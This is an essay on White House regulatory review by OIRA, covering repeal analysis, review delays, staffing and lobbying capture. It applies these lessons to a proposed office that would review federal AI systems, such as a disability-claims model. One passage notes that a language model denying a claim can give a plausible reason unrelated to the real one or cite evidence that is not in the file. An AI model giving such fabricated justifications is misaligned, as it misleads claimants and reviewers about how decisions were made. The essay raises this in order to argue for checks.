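Executive Order 12866 applies to changes in existing rules as well as to new ones. When an agency repeals a rule, it counts the costs it removes as benefits of the repeal, and the benefits it gives up as costs. Stawasz, in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applies this to OIRA's totals for fiscal year 2023. Rules with estimates of both benefits and costs had benefits of at least $49 billion and costs of at most $19 billion, so repealing them all would cause a net loss of at least $30 billion. These are the agencies' own estimates, with the weaknesses that Hahn, Dudley and Ellig found, but an agency that now thinks they were wrong should have to explain why.

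Recent policy has mostly counted the costs of rules. In 2017, President Trump required agencies to eliminate two rules for each new one, and in 2025 he raised this to ten. The 2025 order also required the total cost of that fiscal year's new rules, after subtracting savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero", as OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) explains. Neither requirement counts benefits, so an agency that repealed a rule with $1 billion in costs and $3 billion in benefits would get credit for saving $1 billion.

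In October 2025, OIRA's acting administrator shortened the review of repeals and told agencies to presume that repeals do not trigger "substantive analytic requirements", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* counted 59 significant deregulatory actions and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026, so the lighter treatment may now cover about two thirds of significant rules. Decisions not to act get even less attention, because an agency that leaves a hazard alone usually has no draft to send to OIRA.

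Defenders of the October memo argue that repeal has benefits that an ordinary analysis misses. According to Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*, the memo's main arguments are that repeals restore people's freedom to pursue their own interests, that several repeals together may do more good than the sum of their separate effects, and that the original analyses were only uncertain forecasts.

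Some also think that review used to favor regulation. Crews (2023) objected in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg* that President Biden had warned agencies against policies with "harmful anti-regulatory or deregulatory effects", which Crews reads as treating deregulation as harmful in itself. The wording could also refer only to repeals that do harm, but it gave agencies little reason to look for beneficial ones.

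The argument about freedom is weak. Stawasz points out that the original rule's costs already included reduced choice and higher prices, so adding "liberty" counts them twice. The argument about combined effects is better, and Executive Order 12866 directs agencies to consider cumulative costs. But benefits can accumulate too, for instance in a town with dirty air, dirty water and unsafe workplaces. Uncertainty about the original forecasts is a reason for more analysis at repeal, when the agency may have years of data on what the rule did. Another post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the memo also leaves out the interests of people who made plans around the existing rules.

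An AI review office could easily develop a similar imbalance. It would see every proposed system in detail, but nobody would submit the manual process that the system was meant to replace, however slow or inaccurate that process was.

### What the standard for AI would measure

OIRA's reviewers can start from a total in dollars, which would be harder for an office reviewing AI systems. An AI system for disability claims, for example, might cut the wait for a decision from months to days, but also wrongly deny some people and give a vendor access to medical records. An analyst could put a dollar value on the shorter wait, but there is no accepted value for the loss of privacy, and a single total would hide who gained and who lost. The office would have to judge the system on several separate measures, and its choice of measures could decide the outcome of the review.

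Suppose an agency tests a system on 100,000 claims. Of these, 90,000 come from one group of claimants, and the system wrongly denies 1 percent of them, or 900. The other 10,000 come from a second group, perhaps people with a rarer kind of disability, and the system wrongly denies 11 percent, or 1,100. The overall error rate is 2 percent, but more than half of the 2,000 wrongful denials fall on the group that files a tenth of the claims. The system would meet a standard that caps the overall rate at 3 percent but fail one that caps each group's rate at 5 percent.

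An error rate also depends on which claims are counted. Those percentages are shares of all claims, including those the agency should deny. If only 4,000 of the 10,000 people in the second group were eligible, the system would have turned away 1,100 of those 4,000, or 27.5 percent. An agency could truthfully report either 11 percent or 27.5 percent.

Small tests can also be inconclusive. If testers checked only 50 claims from the second group and found five wrongful denials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 22 percent, so the office could not tell whether the system met the 5 percent ceiling. The office would have to set both the ceiling and the number of cases an agency must test from each group.

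### A common file of evidence

Caputo's Model and System Dossier would give reviewers the same kinds of evidence about every system. It would require the agency to record how often staff reject the system's output, any known gaps or past biases in the data, and the point at which worsening performance triggers a review.

The agency would also document its attempts to make the system fail, for instance with unusual claims or inputs designed to cause errors. If it decided to deploy a system with a weakness it cannot fix, it would explain why. It would record what it can reconstruct about an individual decision and how reliably. For a vendor's product, it would state what the contract lets it inspect and what the vendor keeps secret.

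Caputo would require more detail for high-stakes systems than for minor ones. The figures on how often staff reject the output would help reviewers judge whether it is a "principal basis" for decisions, as OMB's definition of high-impact AI requires. Separate test results for each group would reveal the 11 percent error rate in the example if the agency had tested enough claims from the second group.

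The Dossier is a file of evidence, so someone still has to decide what result is good enough. Caputo regards the choice of a tolerable error rate as a value judgment and wants agencies to explain it in the record rather than pass it off as a technical detail. OMB's current memorandum requires testing but sets no maximum error rate. Hahn and Dudley's results suggest that agencies will leave the most useful figures out of a required document unless a reviewer sends it back.

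### Limits, comparisons and reasons

A fixed limit, such as the 5 percent ceiling for each group, is easy to check. If the office sets it before testing begins, neither the agency nor the White House can adjust it to suit the result. But a fixed limit can block an improvement. If human staff wrongly deny 15 percent of claims from the second group, the system would fail at 11 percent, even though it would wrongly deny 400 fewer claims in every 10,000.

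The office could instead compare the system with the human process it would replace. Caputo suggests this for false statements by AI, and thinks people make more of them than most of us expect. A comparison would also correct the bias towards leaving things as they are. The office would still have to compare results for each group. Suppose staff now wrongly deny 4 percent of claims from the first group and 6 percent from the second, or 4,200 in all. The system would cut the total to 2,000 but raise the number in the second group from 600 to 1,100.

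Such a comparison requires knowing how often humans make errors, which an agency may never have measured. Caputo notes that people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation, so the office should compare staff who use the system with staff who don't. Testing the model alone wouldn't show which of its errors staff fail to catch. If the existing process is very bad, a system could improve on it and still be unacceptable.

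A duty to give reasons would be the most familiar standard to lawyers, and it would help a claimant decide whether to appeal. Caputo objects that it invites explanations made up after the fact. A language model that denies a claim can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the denial, or cite evidence that isn't in the file. Reviewers can check the citations. They can also change only the fact that supposedly decided the case and see whether the system changes its answer. Even accurate reasons for individual decisions would not reveal that one group had an error rate of 11 percent.

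For benefits claims, the group-by-group comparison with human staff should probably carry the most weight, because it measures what would change for claimants. A fixed outer limit would prevent a bad system from being approved just because the existing process is terrible, and reasons for each decision would give individuals something to challenge. If OMB set the limit by memorandum, a new administration could change it as quickly as one changed the discount rate. The office should therefore publish each group's error rates along with its verdict, so that outsiders can tell whether the system improved or the limit was loosened.

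## Staff, workload and delay

Executive Order 12866 gives OIRA 90 days for most reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB's director can approve more time in writing, or the head of the submitting agency can ask for it. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars ACUS Recommendations to OIRA Fall Short*, the order allows only one extension of up to 30 days, which would cap every review at 120. The cap has little effect if agency heads can request more time, because they work for the same president as OIRA does and so have good reason to ask when OIRA wants an extension.

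An agency may publish its rule once OIRA's review period expires, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. In practice, agencies have waited months or years past the limit.

### How long reviews took

In 2013 Curtis Copeland, a former Congressional Research Service analyst, studied rule review times for the Administrative Conference of the United States. Reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, according to Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013). The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* reports that the number of reviews lasting more than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, and that there were 93 in the first half of 2013 alone.

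OIRA reports the length of a review only when the review ends, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) points out, so these averages can rise because OIRA is finally clearing old rules. If it finishes nine reviews that took 40 days each and one that took 1,000, the one long review raises the average from 40 days to 136.

A count of unfinished reviews avoids this problem. On June 30, 2013, OIRA had 141 rules under review, 38 of them for more than a year. By March 2014, under a new administrator who had made reducing delay a priority, the total had fallen to 105, of which 21 had been under review for more than a year. Fourteen of those 21 had waited more than two years, and one, an EPA proposal that companies report on their use of extremely small engineered particles, had waited more than three.

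### Why they took so long

Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Their most prominent explanation was that some people in the executive branch worried about the political fallout from issuing certain rules, according to *Maybe not surprising, but still upsetting* (2013), a post from the Environmental Defense Fund. The officials were not neutral, since they were describing delays to their own agencies' rules. But review times did rise in 2012, a presidential election year. The even higher average in early 2013 doesn't contradict their explanation, because rules that OIRA held until after the election would have shown up in the figures only then.

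Officials also blamed informal reviews, in which OIRA works through a draft before the agency formally submits it. The Center for Effective Government's account of the study describes informal reviews that lasted many months or years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already reported in 2003 that OIRA believed it had its greatest influence during this stage, and that the formal review was sometimes very brief. The 90-day clock starts only at formal submission, so a rule can spend a year with OIRA and appear in the data as a two-week review. This hides part of OIRA's influence from the public, and it means that every average in this section is a minimum for the time rules spent with OIRA.

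Officials can also use delay to oppose a rule without rejecting it. *Beyond Structure and Process* (Rudalevige, 2017), a history of OIRA drawn from government archives, quotes a 1983 routing slip that extended the review of an Education Department rule. OMB's budget staff had asked for the extension because they thought the rule "unnecessary and programmatically unsound" and wanted to consult their superior.

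The best-known long review concerned silica, a dust that workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete and that causes cancer and other lung disease. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, OIRA held the Labor Department's proposed silica rule for more than two and a half years. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says multi-year reviews probably involve conflicts with presidential policy that are hard to resolve. That explanation is more plausible than slow analysis, since no desk officer needs years to check an analysis. The rule was still only a proposal, so it had yet to go through public comment and a second OIRA review.

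Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that workers were dying while the rule was under review, and cited a federal figure of 200 silica deaths a year. That figure counts all silica deaths, including those the rule would not have prevented, and many of the people who died would have breathed the dust years earlier. But if the rule eventually prevented even half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 100 more deaths, most of them long after the review ended.

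### Review times since then

Reviews now typically take about two and a half months, according to Crews, well above the old average of 50 days. A heavier caseload does not explain the delay, since OIRA conducted 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024 and 669 in 2020. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration's First Year with RegStats* (2026) shows that the number of economically significant final rules fell even more steeply, from 129 in 2024 to 44 in 2025.

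Some rules still wait much longer. On July 19, 2026, OIRA's public list of pending reviews showed that a proposal to tighten food stamp eligibility had been waiting 268 days, and one about which food ingredients count as safe had been waiting 230 days. The list gives the date each rule arrived but no reason for the wait.

The White House has tried to speed up OIRA's review of deregulatory actions. Memorandum M-25-36, the October 2025 memo that lightened the analysis of repeals, also set new time limits of 28 days for reviewing agencies' deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face (Bogardus, 2025, *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*). In the memo, Jeffrey Clark, OIRA's acting administrator, complained of "ossification" that slowed agencies down and burdened the administration's agenda (The Regulatory Review, 2025, *Speeding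 Up the Deregulatory Process*).

The limits are loose. The memo calls them "presumptive" and allows more time for complex reviews and for rules likely to cause major lawsuits, according to the text that Regulation Writers reproduces. Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* notes that the memo also lacks the force of law. The repeal of the "roadless rule", which restricts road building in national forests, is clearly deregulatory, yet on July 19, 2026, it had been at OIRA for 135 days, almost five times the limit. OIRA could perhaps justify this under the exception for litigation, but if every controversial repeal gets more time, the limit will mostly speed up the uncontroversial ones.

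When the limits do hold, outsiders have less time to notice a rule and comment on it. In *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects small businesses and tribal governments to lose the most, because few of them can afford to monitor OMB and dozens of agencies.

Reviews of the independent agencies' rules, which began in 2025, have been much quicker. In the first six months they averaged 17 days (excluding the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), and none took more than 29, according to a blog post quoted in Dunshee's *SEC Proposal Watch* (2026). Dunshee, who writes for corporate lawyers, doubted that the process was working so smoothly, and larger rules have taken longer. In late March 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sent OIRA a proposal to let companies report their results twice a year instead of four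 times. It cleared review about a month later, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026). That is still quick for a major rule, and Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) confirms that SEC reviews have generally finished in under 90 days. However, President Trump had publicly called for the change to company reporting, so OIRA and the SEC were unlikely to disagree about it.

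### Fewer staff and larger rules

OIRA had the equivalent of 90 full-time employees in fiscal year 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number fell to 43 in 2015 and rose to 55 in 2023, with an estimated 58 in each of the next two years. According to a report by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2016), former heads of the office met that year and agreed that it needed to rebuild its capacity because its staff had shrunk by almost half while its duties had grown.

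A January 2025 staff directory listed 62 people at OIRA, but not all of them review rules. About 21 worked in the three branches that cover subjects such as the environment, health and transportation. Others handled statistics, privacy or information policy, and about a third worked in the administrator's office or had no listed branch. Desk officers also review agencies' requests to use forms and surveys under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and more than 1,000 of these requests can be pending at once.

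Each OIRA employee now reviews far fewer rules than in the early 1980s, but more large ones, which need far more work. Rudalevige reports that OIRA reviewed 5,436 rules between February 1981 and the end of 1982, or about 2,900 a year. That was more than 30 a year for each employee, compared with about eight in 2025. But only 54 of those early rules were "major", about 29 a year. In 2025, a smaller staff reviewed 98 economically significant rules, so the number of these large rules per employee has risen roughly fivefold. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, since the $100 million threshold covers smaller rules than it did in 1981.

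Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, examined how the length of more than 22,000 OIRA reviews varied with political factors and with OIRA's staff and workload. Political factors affected review times, but reviews also took longer when OIRA had too few people or too much work. When capacity was low, the president was less able to speed up priority rules. A president who cuts the office to weaken regulation may therefore slow down his own agenda, including repeals.

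A change in staffing affects the whole office at once, so other events in the same years could explain part of this link. For example, the delays of 2012 and 2013 came during an election and its aftermath, but OIRA was also near its smallest then. Both explanations can be true, because a White House that wants to hold back a few rules for political reasons will also delay many others if the office has no spare time.

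### How OIRA built its capacity

According to Rudalevige, OIRA started in 1981 by combining OMB's own regulatory and paperwork staff with about 20 analysts from an anti-inflation agency that Reagan was closing and 25 statisticians from the Commerce Department. It needed them immediately, because by mid-March, a month after Reagan's order, agencies had submitted 144 rules and reports, 79 of them in a single week. The staff designed standard cover sheets, a daily tracking system and weekly reminders of approaching deadlines, and by May the administrator had issued more than a dozen memos on procedure.

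OIRA, which had about 75 staff, soon told its superiors that it needed 93 to keep up with its existing duties and that 114 would be ideal. It had earlier asked for 142. An office always has reasons to ask for more staff, but an earlier program shows what happens when there are too few. President Nixon's review of environmental and safety rules formally applied to many agencies, but OMB had only five people working on it. Jim Tozzi, who helped run the program, told Rudalevige that this was why it rarely reviewed rules from agencies other than EPA.

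OIRA had more trouble finding expertise than finding analysts. Of 45 professionals whose degrees it counted around the time it opened, 17 had trained in economics and eight in mathematics or statistics, but only four in the physical sciences. When EPA was preparing four large radiation rules in 1981, an analyst warned Tozzi that "the staff knows relatively little about them" and that learning would take up a large block of staff time. An AI office would need fewer economists and more people who can test software, and it would be competing with technology companies to hire those testers.

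Rudalevige concludes that a new office and a new procedure are necessary but not sufficient. OIRA also had help from OMB's budget examiners, who controlled money that agencies wanted, and it slowly built a reputation. A president could create an AI review office with one order, but the office could take years to become effective.

### Whether longer reviews are better ones

Longer reviews could be worth the delay if they produced better rules. Comparing long reviews with short ones would not show whether they do, because difficult rules take longer to review and are also more likely to have weak analysis. A fair test would have to compare similar rules that waited for different lengths of time for an unrelated reason, such as a desk officer's sudden departure.

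The indirect evidence is discouraging. In scoring that continued through 2012, the Mercatus Center gave agencies' analyses of 108 economically significant rules an average of 52 percent, even though OIRA reviews such rules. Mercatus blames OIRA's small staff, which numbered 45 in 2014. More staff might help, but delay alone probably would not, because a rule does not improve while it waits in a queue. The longest waits also seem to have come from political disagreement, which extra analysis may not resolve.

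For most rules, formal review is a small part of the total time. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) compared average review times with the total time taken to make economically significant rules in five years between 2002 and 2012. Formal review took between 3 and 9 percent of the total, averaging 5.8 percent. These figures leave out informal review, and an average doesn't show how long review can take in a case like silica. But they suggest that most of the delay occurs at other stages, such as when agencies gather evidence and respond to comments.

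This would be less true for AI. An agency can sometimes buy a system and set it up within months, so a 90-day review could add a third or more to the time before anyone uses it. Long delays could also make the review outdated, because the vendor might replace the underlying model before reviewers finished testing it.

### How many reviewers an AI office would need

If each of the 445 high-impact AI uses took one reviewer 15 working days, reviewing them all would take 6,675 days, or a year's work for about 30 reviewers at 220 days each. That many reviewers would equal more than half of OIRA's current staff.

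The assumption of 15 days is only a guess, but OIRA offers a rough comparison. If the 21 people in its three subject branches did nothing but review rules, they would have had about ten days of staff time for each of the 449 reviews in 2025. Reviewing an AI system should take longer, because someone has to test the system as well as read about it. The AI office would need 10 reviewers if each review took five days, and 81 if each took 40.

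The number of systems is also uncertain. The office could have to review all 445 in its first year and far fewer afterwards. If a quarter of them needed review each year, because they were new or had changed significantly, about eight reviewers would be enough. But Caputo's broader definition would cover more systems, and agencies are adopting AI quickly. Even if the first year's work required exactly 30 reviewers, hiring exactly 30 would be a mistake.

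Systems would not arrive at a steady pace, and some would take much longer to review than others. The simplest formula for a queue of this kind, with random arrivals and one reviewer, is:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The average time in years from submission to decision, including the review itself, is W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals), where capacity is the number of systems the reviewer can finish in a year and arrivals is the number that come in. A reviewer who needs 15 days for each system can finish 14.67 in a year of 220 working days. If agencies send 80 percent of that number, or 11.73 systems, the average time is 1 / 2.93 = 0.34 years, or 75 working days. At 95 percent, or 13.93 systems, it is 1 / 0.73, or about 1.36 years (300 working days). The average time is four times as long because the reviewer's spare capacity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, from 20 percent to 5 percent.

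These figures assume that every reviewer has a separate queue, as if only one person could handle medical systems and only one could handle policing. If 30 reviewers could all take any case, a system would wait only when all of them were busy. The standard formula for a shared queue gives much shorter times:

| Share of capacity in use | Separate queues | One queue shared by 30 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
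| 80% | 75 working days | 15 working days |
| 90% | 150 working days | 17 working days |
| 95% | 300 working days | 22 working days |

A real office would fall somewhere in between, because reviewers specialize but can partly cover for each other. It could save a lot of time by training reviewers to handle more than one kind of system, and it could also hire more of them. To handle 445 systems a year, the office would need about 38 reviewers working at 80 percent of capacity, or about 32 at 95 percent. With separate queues, cutting those six posts would reduce the number of reviewers by 16 percent and make the average review take about four times as long. At OIRA's 2023 cost of about $270,000 per employee, the six posts would cost around $1.6 million a year, though technical staff might be more expensive.

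### What waiting would cost

The disability system discussed earlier would cut wrongful denials from 4,200 to 2,000 in every 100,000 claims. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, a review lasting 75 working days would lead to about 750 wrongful denials that the system would have avoided, and a review lasting 300 working days would lead to about 3,000. These estimates don't yet account for how the errors fall on different groups.

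Suppose some of the systems agencies submit are bad. Each would add 2,200 wrongful denials a year and run for two years before anyone noticed, so a review that stopped one would prevent 4,400. With 75-day reviews, the office would prevent more wrongful denials than it caused if at least 15 percent of the systems were bad. With 300-day reviews, at least 41 percent would have to be bad.

This generously assumes that reviewers catch every bad system, but it ignores any improvements agencies would make because they expected a review. Nobody knows what share of federal systems are this bad, but 15 percent seems possible and 41 percent seems unlikely. So review could easily be worthwhile in a well-staffed office and harmful in an overloaded one, even with equally skilled reviewers.

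### Ways to shorten the queue

The office could sort systems by risk and give the simpler ones a shorter check. If half of the 445 systems took three days instead of 15, the office would need about 18 reviewers instead of 30. But agencies would have a reason to make systems look simple, so the random checks for mislabelled systems would also have to cover those given the shorter check. The office should also sort by potential harm, whereas OMB's shorter time limits for repeals follow the White House's priorities.

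Borrowing technical staff from agencies would help when many systems needed review at once. OIRA considered this in 1981. But a borrowed engineer might review a system built by colleagues and then return to work with them. The office could bar borrowed staff from reviewing their own agency's systems, but agencies with few AI specialists would still be reluctant to lend them. Contractors would be easier to find, but some of them sell AI to the same agencies.

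OIRA depends on the money Congress gives OMB each year, however many rules it has to review. If agencies paid the AI office a fee for each review, its funding would grow with its workload. But fees would also give agencies another reason to mislabel a system or combine several systems into one submission, and they would burden small agencies most. An office that relied on fees might also hesitate to tell agencies that a system didn't need review. A charge based on each agency's total technology budget would avoid most of these problems, though funding would respond more slowly to a surge in AI projects.

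The office could also publish a reason whenever a review runs late. This would take almost no work and would distinguish delays caused by missing test results, which the agency can fix, from those caused by a shortage of reviewers or a dispute at the White House. Officials might write "review continuing" every time, but requiring them to choose from a short list of reasons and name the official responsible would make that harder. The public record should also show when reviewers first saw any material about the system. Otherwise, the office could meet its deadlines by moving the work into an informal stage, as OIRA has done.

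The strongest remedy is approval by default, which would let an agency go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The silica case suggests that this does not work when both sides answer to the president, since the Labor Department waited for years. Public Citizen wanted Congress to set the time limit instead, and a statute would give an agency a stronger legal basis for proceeding. But default approval would favor the wrong systems, because the most complicated ones take the longest to review and would be the most likely to go into use without a decision.

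Agencies could also exploit the deadline. In 1987, OIRA's administrator accused the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, of "deadline brinksmanship". OSHA had put off acting for two years until an angry court ordered it to issue a rule almost at once, which left OIRA little time to object. An agency could do the same with AI by submitting a new system just before the contract for the old one expired. Starting the clock only when the agency had filed complete test results would make this harder, but the office could then delay a system by repeatedly calling the file incomplete. The Administrative Conference considered a similar idea for OIRA, stopping the clock while an agency answered questions, but dropped it after critics objected. To prevent such delays, the office could have ten days to identify everything missing from the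 file, after which the clock would start.

When the deadline passed, the agency could get permission for a limited trial instead of full approval. For instance, it might use the disability system on 5 percent of claims, with staff checking every denial before it took effect. The agency would not have to wait indefinitely, few claimants would be at risk, and the reviewers would get evidence from real cases while they finished the review.

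## Meetings with outside interests and the risk of capture

While OIRA is reviewing a rule, anyone can ask for a meeting to argue for or against it. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), Cass Sunstein describes how these meetings worked while he ran the office from 2009 to 2012. He knew of no request that OIRA had turned down, whether from a company, a public interest group, a state government or a congressional staff. The OIRA staff reviewing the rule attended and always invited the agency that had written it. Other White House offices could also send someone, such as the science office when a rule raised a scientific question.

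OIRA chose to meet with anyone who asked. An OMB spokesman once said that an executive order required this, but the Center for Progressive Reform pointed out that no order did.

Unlike these meetings, public comments are written, so anyone can read and answer them. A meeting at OIRA can also take place before the agency has published its proposal, when outsiders have no official text to discuss, or after the comment period has closed, when opponents have no formal chance to reply. OIRA logs who came, whom they represented and which rule they discussed, and this log became clearer after GAO recommended improving it. But Sunstein notes that OIRA does not summarize what people said.

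### Who comes, and what happens to the rules

In *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011), Rena Steinzor, Michael Patoka and James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform examined OIRA's records of 1,080 meetings held between October 2001 and June 2011. Outsiders made 5,759 appearances, about 65 percent of them on behalf of industry and 12 percent on behalf of public interest groups. Industry's share fell only modestly between presidents, from 68 percent under George W. Bush to 62 percent under Obama. About 43 percent of the meetings took place before the agency published its proposal.

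Steinzor's *The Case for Abolishing Centralized White House Regulatory Review* (2012) argues for ending this kind of review, so she was not a neutral investigator. But the counts come from OIRA's own records, and Sunstein does not dispute the imbalance. He says OIRA is not responsible for it, because OIRA does not choose who asks to meet. The Regulatory Review's *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context* (2011) objected that agencies were issuing more rules under Obama, which gave OIRA more to review. That could explain why there were more meetings or more altered rules, but not industry's share of the attendees.

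The study found that a rule with a meeting was 29 percent more likely to change during review than a rule without one, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*. This association could easily arise even if the meetings had no effect. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rules, 200 are controversial. OIRA ignores lobbyists and changes 90 percent of the controversial rules and 60 percent of the others. Lobbyists ask for meetings on half of the controversial rules but only 5 percent of the others. OIRA would then change 114 of the 140 rules with meetings (81 percent) and 546 of the 860 without (63 percent), so rules with meetings would be 28 percent more likely to change.

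The study also found that 12 percent of reviews with meetings lasted more than 120 days. The meetings may have caused some of the delay, but a long review also gives people more time to request a meeting.

Earlier studies drew more cautious conclusions. The legal scholar Steven Croley (2003) used simple tables and correlations to compare 1990s rules that had meetings with those that did not. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) reports that he found most rules with meetings changed during review, but did not conclude that the lobbying was responsible. He also had to rely on OMB's own record of whether a rule had changed, which did not distinguish minor edits from major ones. Also in 2003, GAO found that for seven of the 11 rules it examined, at least some of OMB's recommendations resembled what outside parties had requested. GAO did not conclude that those parties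 had caused the changes, and OIRA's analysts could have noticed the same problems independently.

### A test based on the text

Haeder and Yackee avoided that problem by using software to measure how much the text of a final rule changed between the version the agency submitted to OIRA and the version it published. They studied 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Agencies had already dealt with the public comments before submitting these rules, so changes at this stage were more likely to come from the review.

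Groups had met OMB about only 126 of these rules, or 8.3 percent. Since lobbyists choose which rules to contest, Haeder and Yackee first estimated what made a rule likely to attract lobbying, then tested whether rules that attracted more of it changed more. In the second step, they compared heavy with light lobbying across 119 rules, controlling for factors such as a rule's length, its economic importance and how often OIRA had already reviewed it.

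Each additional group that lobbied was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more change in a rule's text, or about 12 points for 20 more groups. Each additional professional lobbying firm was associated with 1.9 points more change. These differences are large, since half of the rules changed by no more than 11 percent.

The evidence is much weaker for the most often cited finding, that business lobbying worked and public interest lobbying did not. Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with 2.3 points more change, a statistically significant result. Each meeting attended only by public interest groups was associated with 5.0 points more change, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from –1.4 to 11.4. The data therefore don't show that public interest groups had less effect per meeting. They also don't show that industry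 did best when nobody opposed it, because industry's critics could have attended a separate meeting on the same rule. Haeder and Yackee tested directly whether rules changed more when all the groups were of the same type, and found no significant effect.

Haeder and Yackee describe their results as an association that may or may not be causal. A badly drafted rule would attract more lobbyists and also need more rewriting, and none of their controls fully captures how badly a rule is drafted. The amount of change also does not show whether anyone got what they wanted. Haeder and Yackee read the changes and rated their importance, and the results were similar, but they did not measure whether the changes made rules stricter or weaker.

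Two of their examples come closer to showing influence. Drug companies and related groups lobbied OMB about a Food and Drug Administration rule that would phase out certain inhalers, and one asked for a later phase-out date for a widely used asthma drug. The final rule gave that drug an extra year. In the other case, the union for Social Security's administrative law judges, who hear appeals over benefits, met with OMB about a rule limiting the judges' discretion. The final version dropped a minimum number of cases per judge and turned a mandatory scheduling program into a three-year pilot. In both cases, the changes matched objections the group or its members had raised, though someone inside government could have raised them too.

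### Does OIRA only listen?

Sunstein describes OIRA's role in the meetings as passive. Its staff did not solicit meetings, state positions, volunteer information or answer questions, and were there to listen. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* reports that he denies the meetings influence decisions, but suggests that groups would be unlikely to hold so many if they thought them useless. Lobbyists might want a meeting mainly to show a client that they had tried, so the number of meetings is weak evidence of influence. Still, an official who stays quiet in a meeting can later use what was said, and listening would be pointless if it never changed anyone's mind.

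Sunstein accepts that meetings with outside interests could in principle lead to "epistemic capture", his term for the way officials who hear mostly from one side may come to share its view without any favoritism or bad faith. An official who met nobody might even be more neutral.

### Why a generalist office might be harder to capture

All of these studies are about OIRA, so they cannot show whether industry would have done better or worse if the agencies had decided alone. Livermore and Revesz think industry might have done better, as they wrote in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), a decade before Revesz ran OIRA.

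*The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) summarizes an argument based on what a relationship with officials is worth to a company. A company that deals with the same specialized agency year after year has good reason to spend money on getting to know its staff. The same spending pays off less often at OIRA, because OIRA reviews rules on every subject. A pesticide maker might care about half of the rules from one office at EPA, but only two or three of the hundreds that OIRA reviews each year.

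OIRA also asks other agencies for their views, and a company with friends in one department is unlikely to have friends in all the others. Cost-benefit analysis has accepted professional methods and counts effects on everyone, including people who never ask for a meeting. Presidents have usually chosen OIRA administrators who know regulation well but have few ties to particular industries.

The argument is plausible but mainly theoretical. To test it, a researcher would have to compare how often business gets the outcome it wants at an agency and at OIRA on similar rules. Haeder and Yackee cite earlier work that found a bias towards business in public comment as well, so the imbalance at OIRA does not prove that central review made the bias worse.

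Livermore and Revesz see one serious flaw in OIRA's procedure: a company can avoid it by persuading an agency to do nothing. They would have OIRA examine petitions for new rules that agencies have rejected or left unanswered. An AI office could take similar petitions from people who think an agency is using a risky system without review, and then use its call-in power.

### One office and a few suppliers

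On this theory, OIRA is hard to capture because any one company has a stake in only a few of its cases. This may not be true of an AI office. Contractors build many of the agencies' systems, and even small contractors may base their products on models from the same few large companies. If one company's model ran in 30 percent of the 445 high-impact systems, that company would have an interest in about 134 reviews. Although the office would review medical, policing and benefits systems, its relationship with that supplier would be much like a specialized agency's relationship with a company it regulates.

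A central AI office would let a supplier focus its efforts to win over officials in one place. Without that office, the supplier has to win over officials at many agencies, although some of them, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, are already large targets.

An AI review also lacks an agency to argue against the industry. When EPA proposes to limit a pollutant, the industry may lobby against the rule, but EPA defends it. When a benefits agency submits a system it has bought, the agency and the supplier both want approval, and nobody else in the meeting would be affected by the system's errors. A competitor that lost the contract might point out flaws and would have the expertise to find them, but it would want the agency to buy its own product, which could wrongly deny just as many claims.

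The office would also depend on suppliers for information more than OIRA depends on industry. A reviewer of an AI system may have to ask the supplier what data it used, which failures it knows about and what changed in the latest version. Caputo points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce while it adopts AI, so the submitting agency may have nobody who can check the answers. And because the office and AI suppliers would recruit the same people, a reviewer who hopes to work for a supplier later may go easy on it even without the promise of a job.

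Consulting other agencies would help less than it does at OIRA if they used the same supplier and did not want to cast doubt on their own systems. But one of them might already have found a fault in the product, and a central office could compare the supplier's answers across agencies, which no agency can do alone. Methods for testing AI are less settled than those for cost-benefit analysis, so suppliers could heavily influence what counts as a good test.

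The people a system affects would usually be absent from these meetings. They often would not know that a review was under way, and even if they did, no one person would have enough at stake to justify hiring a lobbyist. In the disability example, the system wrongly denied 1,100 claims in the smaller group of 10,000. If each denial cost the claimant $15,000, the total loss would be $16.5 million, which might exceed the value of the contract. But nobody would know in advance whose claims the system would get wrong, and the average loss across the group would be $1,650.

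### A closed period for contacts

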